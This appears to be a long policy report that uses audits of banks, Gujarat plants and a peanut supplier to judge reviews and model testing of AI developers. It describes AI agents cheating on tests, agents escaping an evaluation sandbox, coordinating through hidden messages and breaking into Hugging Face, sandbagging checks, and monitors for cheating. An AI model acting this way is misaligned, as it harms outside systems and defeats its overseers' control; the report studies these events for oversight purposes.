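Near the end of the second year, engineers checked readings at plants in both groups. The table shows how often the readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, fell just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

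| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, whereas the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors falsely reported about two-thirds of these, or about 29% of all readings, as within it. A regulator would have learned almost nothing from these reports about which plants were dirty.

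The reform assigned auditors to plants and paid them centrally, instead of letting plants hire them. It cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Plants with assigned auditors also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation for the false reports.

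The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The new system did not end false reporting, as auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the engineers found. Plants may have cleaned up only because they feared the regulator, which had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the trial.

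The Gujarat auditors were measuring a result, and an engineer with the same equipment could show that a reading was false. An auditor who judges how well a board oversees its managers has more room to be generous, because nobody can check that judgment with an instrument. The payer's influence on process ratings could well be greater than it was there.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study that links this influence to later failure more directly. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one credit rating agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between their judgements predicted which ratings the agency would later cut.

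### The peanut plant with a superior grade

Food companies often rely on private audits of their suppliers. In March 2008 an auditor from the American Institute of Baking (AIB) inspected a plant run by the Peanut Corporation of America and rated its overall food safety "SUPERIOR". According to The New York Times' *Food safety problems slip past private inspectors*, he was inspecting the plant on behalf of Kellogg and other customers, but the Peanut Corporation paid for the audit and knew he was coming. He had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. His expertise was in fresh produce, he did not know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella, and his job did not require him to test for it.

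AIB gave the company's Georgia and Texas plants the same top grade that year, Supermarket News reported. By March 2009 a salmonella outbreak from the company's products had made at least 691 people ill, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). The outbreak was also blamed for at least nine deaths. Salmonella was also found at the Texas plant, according to Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009). Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee that investigated, saw "an obvious and inherent conflict of interest" in the audits.

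Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the Georgia plant in 2002 and the Texas plant in 2006. In Georgia they found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella, and they found similar problems in Texas. Nestlé refused to buy from the company. Its auditors judged the supplier correctly, unlike the auditor that the supplier paid.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because Nestlé's visits took place years earlier and its auditors may have known more about peanuts or had more time. AIB's chief executive, James Munyon, complained of selective reporting and pointed out that another auditor had also given the peanut company a glowing report in 2008, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). If two auditors made the same mistake, one man's carelessness probably wasn't the cause, but payment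 or short visits could have been. Gujarat is much better evidence about payment, because the plants that could choose their auditor were selected at random. The peanut plants are also famous because people died, and nobody has counted the plants with the same grade that never poisoned anyone.

The overall grade also didn't reflect a warning that one auditor had written down. Representative Henry Waxman told the hearing that an earlier outside audit of the Georgia plant had found no critical control points, which are steps that control a hazard, such as heating food enough to kill bacteria. CIDRAP News reported that Kellogg responded to the outbreak by requiring suppliers to sample their plants for contamination. Kellogg also asked for yearly FDA inspections of plants that make high-risk foods. Sampling gives buyers test results to check, and suppliers don't pay FDA inspectors.

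### Learning to pass the audit

The Peanut Corporation's plants and the plants in Gujarat agreed the dates of their audits in advance. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could run its pollution controls or run its boiler less hard on the day. Even an honest auditor would then report a figure that was accurate for that day but misleading about the rest of the year.

Banks also prepare for examinations. Correia and colleagues found that banks were slightly more likely than usual to revise their published accounts in the two months before one. Supervisors should welcome an early revision if it corrects a mistake, because it improves the bank's information, whereas switching on a plant's filters for a day improves only the plant's score.

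*Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits and concluded that they mostly tidied up paperwork and did little about serious hazards. A manager can close an audit finding by rewriting a procedure in an afternoon, while replacing a worn valve may mean stopping production. If his bonus depends on the audit score, he gains as much from the quicker fix as from the better one.

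A firm that does this will score higher next year without being any safer. If most firms do it, their scores will gather near the top of the scale, as the Gujarat readings did just below the limit, and the audit will no longer distinguish between the firms. A paperwork correction can still matter, though. The operators at Longford had no current procedure for the hazard that killed two of their colleagues. A list of corrective actions can't show whether the firms went on to have more accidents, so the study explains how an audit might lose its value but doesn't measure how much it loses.

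The same behaviour would undermine one of Rossi's proposed measures for banks, the number and severity of supervisory criticisms. If supervisors used this measure to set insurance premiums, a bank with as many open findings as Silicon Valley Bank had would have a strong reason to close them quickly, and the easiest way would be to write new documents.

### What researchers and regulators can correct

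The payer's influence is the easiest of these distortions to reduce. A regulator can assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and check a sample of their work, as in Gujarat. For a process rating, a second assessor who has not seen the first score and does not work for the firm could check the result. Both assessors could miss the same problems, so their agreement would not prove the score right. But if auditors chosen by firms gave consistently better scores than the checkers did, the difference would measure the bias.

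When banks get their examiners by chance, researchers can estimate how much a harsher rating changes a bank's odds of failing, and so partly adjust for the effect of regulators acting on the rating. The method works only for banks on which examiners might disagree. Every examiner would give a 5 to a bank with no capital left, so there is no similar bank with a better rating to compare it with.

Researchers can also choose an outcome that the rating can't alter, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they looked at loans that banks had made before the examination. In studies of closures, researchers could count the banks that turned out to have large losses, whether supervisors closed them or a healthier bank bought them. An insolvent bank would then not be counted as a survivor because its supervisor was lenient.

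Repairing an industrial plant may show whether a warning about it was right. If an inspector suspects corrosion in a vessel, and engineers open it and find corrosion, the inspector was right even though no accident happens. Regulators could record what engineers find each time they follow up a warning, including when they find nothing. This method is much less useful for criticisms of management, because replacing a manager doesn't show what the manager would have done by staying.

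Preparation for the audit is the hardest distortion to correct. Regulators can visit without notice, change the questions from year to year, and have assessors inspect valves and filters as well as the procedures for them. The FDA results suggest that changing the investigator helps too. These measures can't fix past scores, and a researcher who has only those can't tell which firms earned them and which prepared for the visit. She could, however, check whether the scores predicted failure better in the first years of a scheme than later.

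## Reviewing an AI developer's governance or testing its models

Schemes for assessing AI developers are only a few years old, and their designers still disagree about whether to review the company's governance or test its models. A test score measures an outcome, as a bank's capital ratio does, but outsiders can sometimes produce one without the company's help.

### The case for reviewing the company

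The fullest version of this case began as an argument about whom the law should cover. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds become outdated quickly. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, gained much of their ability by spending longer on each question. The small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many larger models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

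The argument about the sources of risk settles what to assess, but the argument about thresholds doesn't, because a law that covers companies could still require only model tests. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or quietly abolish a committee meant to prevent such theft, and model tests would detect neither. Risks can also arise when a developer combines systems. For example, a capable model with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with that knowledge may each pass a test and still be dangerous together. Developers also use models internally, sometimes without ever releasing them.

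Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to financial firms, where a lapse in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drugmaker's actions seldom make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, so drug regulators can concentrate on the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law triggered by a model's dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. They concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, rules for the largest companies would no longer be enough.

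Their paper explains why someone should look inside the company. It doesn't show that a reviewer who does can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one, and it takes no position on what the rules should require, which could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction errors" for the mistakes that come from examining only part of a company. A developer may show auditors its best-behaved model while its own staff use a riskier one. A new tool or a looser filter can make last month's test results misleading. A company may protect its public product well but keep the files that contain the model on a poorly secured server. In each case the auditor's finding is correct but is weak evidence about the company as a whole. They want auditors to examine the models, computing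 hardware and governance together, partly because knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

### The case for testing the models

An outsider can give the same tasks to models from several companies, repeat them, and publish the results for others to check, which is not possible with a description of a company's safety culture. Power's complaint that auditors examine records instead of work also applies less to tests, because a test examines the work. However, a developer can train a model to pass a known test, much as a factory can prepare for an announced audit.

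A governance review provides the best recent evidence against relying on what companies say. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, grades the leading developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. A reviewer who gave credit for those pledges in 2025 would have counted safeguards that were weakened or gone a year later.

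METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to the technology news site eWEEK (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

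This partly supports testing, because METR ran the tasks itself, caught the cheating and could report both figures. An interviewer asking about the company's policies would probably have missed the cheating. But a single score is a poor basis for comparing models when the scoring rule can change it more than twentyfold, especially if some models cheat more than others.

Tests can also miss abilities, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different instructions, better tools or more time. Models like o1, for example, do better with more time. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most outside testers had only an ordinary user's access, and that companies often changed their systems without inviting anyone to test them again. Tests can overstate abilities too, if a model saw the questions during training.

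A model that recognises a test could also behave differently during it, or hold back an ability on purpose. METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 by using AI to review the model's written reasoning, and judged it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming. But METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also increased METR's confidence in the results.

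METR's checklist suggests that tests of a model can depend on what its developer says about itself. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but testers often have to rely on the developer to tell them how it trained the model and whether customers will get the same version. A good test therefore requires looking inside the company at some point. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether the versions match by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models.

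### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's processes and testing both failed during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. Its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's process failed before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages where other agents could read them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed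 testing. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI began to halt the evaluation only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which Hugging Face had detected and stopped on its own.

A governance review might have found that research staff's observations did not reliably reach the people responsible for security, or that on-call staff had no clear rule for stopping a test. Either problem would have been easier to find once the warnings were on file. But the first warning came only about 40 days before the July response, so a reviewer who visited once a year on a random date would have had about a one-in-nine chance of arriving between the two.

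The test was also badly designed for models this persistent. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident, which suggests that agents with no legitimate way to succeed caused most of the damage.

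Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen no sign of it. The agents' behavior is strong evidence that models reason about how people will grade them, which is part of what a model would need to hide an ability.

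The records of the models' behavior were more informative. When OpenAI reviewed them, it found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts. Its investigators might not have found the pattern in June, because they relied on a monitoring tool that they had improved with hindsight. Still, this is an argument for testing how models tend to behave as well as what they can do, and for doing it during training.

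The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so tests of released products would not have included it. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this gap a year earlier. OpenAI was testing the model, but the test itself created the danger. Whether a company runs such hazardous tests safely is a question about governance.

Outside investigators examined only part of the failure. OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could examine how the agents behaved in the week of the attack, but the warnings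 in May and June came before the main period they studied. The public account of why staff did not act on those warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to examine the models' motives and how training produced them. Finding out why people let the test continue would require different questions and probably different investigators.

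Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI paused two weeks of training, put its largest planned training run on hold and began to rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### How the existing reviews gather evidence and score

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six subject areas. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes the averages and keeps the individual grades confidential. The table gives the overall result and the results for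 four of the six areas.

| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C− | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | F | D |
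| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D− |

Companies that do well in one area tend to do well in the others, perhaps because careful companies are careful about everything. But the experts work mainly from what companies publish or write in the questionnaire, so a company that discloses more also gives them more evidence to credit. Ten of the 37 indicators measure information sharing directly, and each of the top three companies scored best in that area.

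Averaging seven opinions reduces the influence of any one harsh or lenient grader, and such influence was a problem with bank examiners. But the institute doesn't publish the individual grades, so outsiders can't measure how much the experts disagreed. Agarwal and colleagues could do this for banks. Some of the evidence is models' scores on safety tests, so the overall grade measures results as well as process, like a Management score that counts a bank's profits.

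Some of the panel's comments resemble what a bank examiner would write. It recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling the company's safety advisory group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. It gave Meta some credit for its whistleblowing policy but said the company undermined that policy by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. The panel could compare Meta's policy with its practice because the dispute was public.

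The "Safety frameworks" column grades the documents in which companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks. The panel mainly criticized these documents for lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− despite having published no framework. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so these two grades are as much a measure of the regulation as of the companies.

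A grade for a company's safety framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outsiders check this. When they wrote, twelve companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission such reviews.

In the simplest version of their proposal, one of the big accounting firms would read documents about how the company plans to govern itself, such as its published policies and organisation chart. The most demanding version adds technical experts, staff interviews, internal records and access to monitoring systems and code. Reviewers could judge compliance directly against the framework's wording, break the framework into specific controls and check each one, or rate how well developed each process is.

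These versions would probably have produced very different findings at OpenAI. Interviews with members of two teams might have revealed that a warning had stalled between them, but the organisation chart would not have. Power would expect companies to prefer the simplest version, which is also the cheapest.

Homewood and colleagues also list drawbacks. Reviewers may leak secrets, and the paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may censor themselves in interviews, and a mistaken review can give false comfort. A compliance review doesn't assess whether the framework is good enough, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily, much as a factory with a poor injury record could get a safety certificate.

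Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge the company's practices against both outside standards and its own promises. They define four levels of audit, based on how much the auditor can see.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | When the paper expected it to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system in some depth, written statements, interviews with key staff | Already, in early pilots |
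| 2 | Months | Several systems, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Years | Every model in full, with authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough to detect deliberate deception by the company | Not yet |

They recommend level 1 for advanced developers in general and level 2 for the leading ones. A level 1 audit of OpenAI's best-known product would probably have missed the research model behind the July break-in. At level 2 the auditors could have asked for records of earlier incidents and how staff had escalated them, but the records would have helped only if someone had written down the observations made in May.

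Auditors would report the level they reached and the assumptions they made, and the results would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. This deals with stale ratings better than a yearly grade does. The proposal still depends on companies agreeing to take part, since developers today choose which outsiders to admit and often influence what those outsiders may publish.

These proposals come from overlapping groups of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, as did several of Homewood's co-authors. Other contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI models or certify products and could gain work from an auditing requirement. Like Scott's proposals for bank supervision, these may be right, but they come partly from people with a stake in the outcome.

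### What the law requires

Three American states now regulate the largest AI developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so they mainly regulate companies' processes.

| Law | In force | Published safety framework | Yearly outside audit | Reports of critical safety incidents |
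|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | No | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, in two stages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, so a company's promises about its own conduct become legal duties. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the California law by not following its own framework, and that OpenAI rejects the accusation.

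The duty also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than one with numerical limits. This may partly explain why leading developers have weakened their pledges, although competition between them would be enough of a reason.

The laws are less specific about tests. KPMG's *State AI safety laws* (2026) says developers must publish information about their safety protocols, including risk assessments. The developers choose the tests, and no score prevents them from releasing a model. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, goes further and says no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

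The Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 comes closest to the proposals of Homewood and colleagues. It requires large developers to "retain" an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says in *Show Your Work* (2026) that the auditors will check each company against its own standards, and that New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after heavy lobbying by the industry. Developers will apparently hire the auditors who judge them, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audits as part of the second stage of the law, so the first results will take some time.

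Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, describes how a developer can show that it meets these duties. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and security, whereas the California and New York laws fully cover only security. The European rules therefore call for both governance review and model testing, with more emphasis on testing than the American rules.

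Most of these laws did not cover the July break-in. California requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The European duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had not done so with its research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. New York's law was not yet in force. Its deadline is shorter, but the definitions in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) also focus on deaths, injuries and very large losses, so it is doubtful that a similar incident in 2027 would count.

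Companies would therefore have no clear duty to report near misses, which regulators of nuclear plants and oil platforms study because disasters are so rare. New York's reports will also be exempt from its public records law. Like secret bank ratings, they could be useful to the state but give outside researchers nothing to analyse.

New York is building the capacity to review AI developers' governance and to test their models. On 10 November 2026 it opened registration for large developers, which the Department of Financial Services will supervise. The department also supervised Signature Bank, whose Management score stayed satisfactory until shortly before it failed. The state also announced a research centre that will test the safety of advanced AI systems and help the department review companies' frameworks, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*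 (張, 2026). If the same people see a company's framework and test its models, they could notice when the test results don't match the framework. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the state classes as large. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law a week after registration opened.

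California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has relied on broader legal claims. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the break-in, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The case could make public more of the company's internal records than any review has, but because the failure is already known, people will judge that evidence with hindsight, as they do in an accident inquiry.

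The federal administration regularly holds back new models under criteria it has not specified, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Outsiders can't tell whether those decisions depend on tests, the companies' conduct or something else. Officials are also considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all the leading developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then the courts, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs website. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would stifle companies. Such a body could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

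## What the record implies for governance reviews of AI developers

Paying auditors from a common fund would remove one known bias from reviews of AI developers. It would not show whether their scores predict which developers will have serious accidents, and nobody has the data to check that yet. The record from banks, plants and hospitals is the best substitute, though only some of it applies.

### Which findings carry over

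Bank ratings were most accurate in the last year before failure. That accuracy probably won't carry over to AI developers, because a failing bank loses money for months or years and its supervisor usually picks the day it closes. An AI developer can be growing and profitable on the day its agents break into another company's computers. The warnings at OpenAI began weeks before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, too late for most twice-yearly grades to reflect them. The best long-range sign of failure at banks was fast loan growth, which has no obvious equivalent at AI developers because nearly all of them are growing fast.

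Bank examiners' judgement added some information beyond the accounts, and judgement on site may add even more at an AI developer. Banks file standard accounts every quarter, whereas developers choose what to publish, so a visitor can learn more. In the study by Beyhaghi and colleagues, visits also made more difference at privately held bank companies, about which outsiders know little. After the July attack, investigators from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first report they questioned how OpenAI had compiled its data, and in their second they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each report, and on the last visit it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Somebody grading published documents would not have known that anything was missing. However, these investigators depended on OpenAI's consent, whereas a bank examiner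 can demand any loan file.

Ratings and accounts together predicted bank failure better than either alone, as expected of two sources that make different mistakes. Researchers could estimate how much weight to give each source because they had data on hundreds of failures. Anyone who combines a governance grade with a test score today has to guess the weights, but can still see when the two disagree. A developer with well-behaved models and a poor governance grade deserves a closer look, as Silicon Valley Bank did when only its Management score was poor. The AI Safety Index averages both kinds of evidence into its overall grade, so readers have to check the six separate areas to find such cases.

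The weakness of scores based on documents applies most directly to AI developers, because most reviews of them so far have been reviews of documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Unusually, the paper gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so other people can check them. But the scores cover only what the companies promised, and many of the promises contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues concluded that this wording makes it difficult to predict what the companies will decide. Scores based on such promises are also unlikely to predict the companies'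 accidents.

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute index reported a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. Its reviewers also complained that the companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. The evidence from Gujarat on who pays the auditor applies here with little adjustment.

Good ratings have also preceded major accidents, and something similar has already happened with AI developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the latest index on 7 July 2026, the day OpenAI launched the test runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had the second-best grade, behind Anthropic. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies, from an internal environment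 that was supposed to be secure.

This is weaker evidence against the index than it looks. Esso's assessors were pleased with Longford, but the index's panel gave OpenAI only a C and Anthropic only a C+. Both companies also build some of the most capable models and test them hard, so they have more chances to have this kind of accident than a company with weaker models, and they disclosed theirs publicly.

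### Where the comparison breaks

Cole and Gunther thought that a forecast needs data on 50 to 100 failures. Correia and colleagues studied roughly 10,000 banks, about 550 of which failed. The July index covers nine companies, and Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counted three major incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments by early September.

One of Moody's three incidents happened while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the models. It isn't obvious whether that counts as a failure by the institute, the developer or both, a question that doesn't arise with banks. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the main databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and use different definitions. Wei and Heim's definition, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose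 AI*, includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. A developer could have thousands of incidents a year under that definition but might have none under one that requires deaths.

Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely a system is used, and how often each use causes harm. In an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI had the most reported incidents of any developer. Its number rose sharply in 2023, the year after it released ChatGPT, which probably reflects the number of users more than safety. The developer was unknown in almost half of all incidents. A researcher who compared these counts with the index would find the most incidents at a company near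 the top of the index, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Incident data are better for driverless cars, whose operators must report both incidents and distance travelled. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use a rate of incidents per distance. Nobody publishes an equivalent rate for AI agents, such as break-ins per million hours of work.

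Scores for AI developers also go out of date quickly. Of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, five changed grade in seven months. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. Some of these changes may come from changes to the index itself, since Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition with 33 indicators and the July one has 37. Once bank ratings were about three quarters old, they predicted failure less well than the banks' accounts did, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. Grades of a company's practices may stay accurate longer than grades of its products, but nobody has measured how long either lasts.

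### Whether model tests can serve as financial ratios

Researchers judged bank examiners' ratings by how much they improved predictions of failure based on financial accounts alone. A fair evaluation of governance reviews needs a similar baseline, and the obvious candidate is the results of tests on AI models. Like financial ratios, these are numbers that outsiders can compare across companies and update often.

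A bank becomes insolvent when its losses use up its capital, so its capital ratio directly measures how much more it can lose. No test score measures how close an AI system is to causing a disaster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but she finds it hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. Cotra works for METR and was one of the three people who investigated the July attack at OpenAI's offices, so she has seen more of the private evidence than most critics.

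Banks' ratios also tend to get worse together as failure approaches, whereas safety tests of AI models often give conflicting results. Gray Swan, a testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes one benchmark for how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks and another for how easily an attacker can hijack them with instructions hidden in what they read. A Google model cheated more than any other, but two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the hardest to hijack, with hijacking rates of 2.3% and 2.5% over 15 attacks, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

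*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement when it compared ten models on seven indicators, including capability, resistance to attack, privacy and transparency. The ranking depended on the indicator, and 13 of the 70 scores were estimates. The FDIC could learn which financial ratios mattered by studying banks that had failed, but without a similar list of failures, nobody can tell which AI test deserves the most weight.

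Test results also depend on what the testers can detect. To measure cheating, AISI used another AI model as a monitor, which read each tested model's reasoning and actions and marked any step that broke the rules. Researchers then checked the monitor against cases of cheating they had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. A model that cheats in ways the monitor doesn't recognise would therefore look better than it is, as a bank does before an examiner makes it report its losses.

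For now, tests can be the baseline that a governance review has to beat, but a low score shouldn't be treated the way a bank supervisor treats low capital. Separating tests of ability from tests of behaviour may help. A test of whether a model can hack into a network indicates how much damage it could do, which is more like the size of a bank's loan book than the quality of its loans. How often a model cheats is more like the share of loans in arrears.

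### Two incidents among seven developers

Even with an agreed definition of failure, there would be very few developers to test a rating on. Suppose reviewers rate seven developers, and two of them have a serious incident over the next two years. There are 21 ways to choose two developers out of seven, so a random ranking would put those two at the bottom 4.8% of the time.

If seven developers were rated and two later failed, even a rating that had ranked those two last would only just pass the usual 5% test of significance. If it had put one of them last and the other third from last, its AUC would be 0.9, better than most of the ratings researchers have tested in other industries. But a rating with no predictive value would do at least that well 9.5% of the time, and reach 0.8 or better nearly one time in five.

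| Developers rated | Developers with a serious incident | Chance that a worthless rating puts exactly those last |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| 7 | 2 | 1 in 21 (4.8%) |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 35 (2.9%) |
| 9 | 2 | 1 in 36 (2.8%) |
| 20 | 2 | 1 in 190 (0.5%) |

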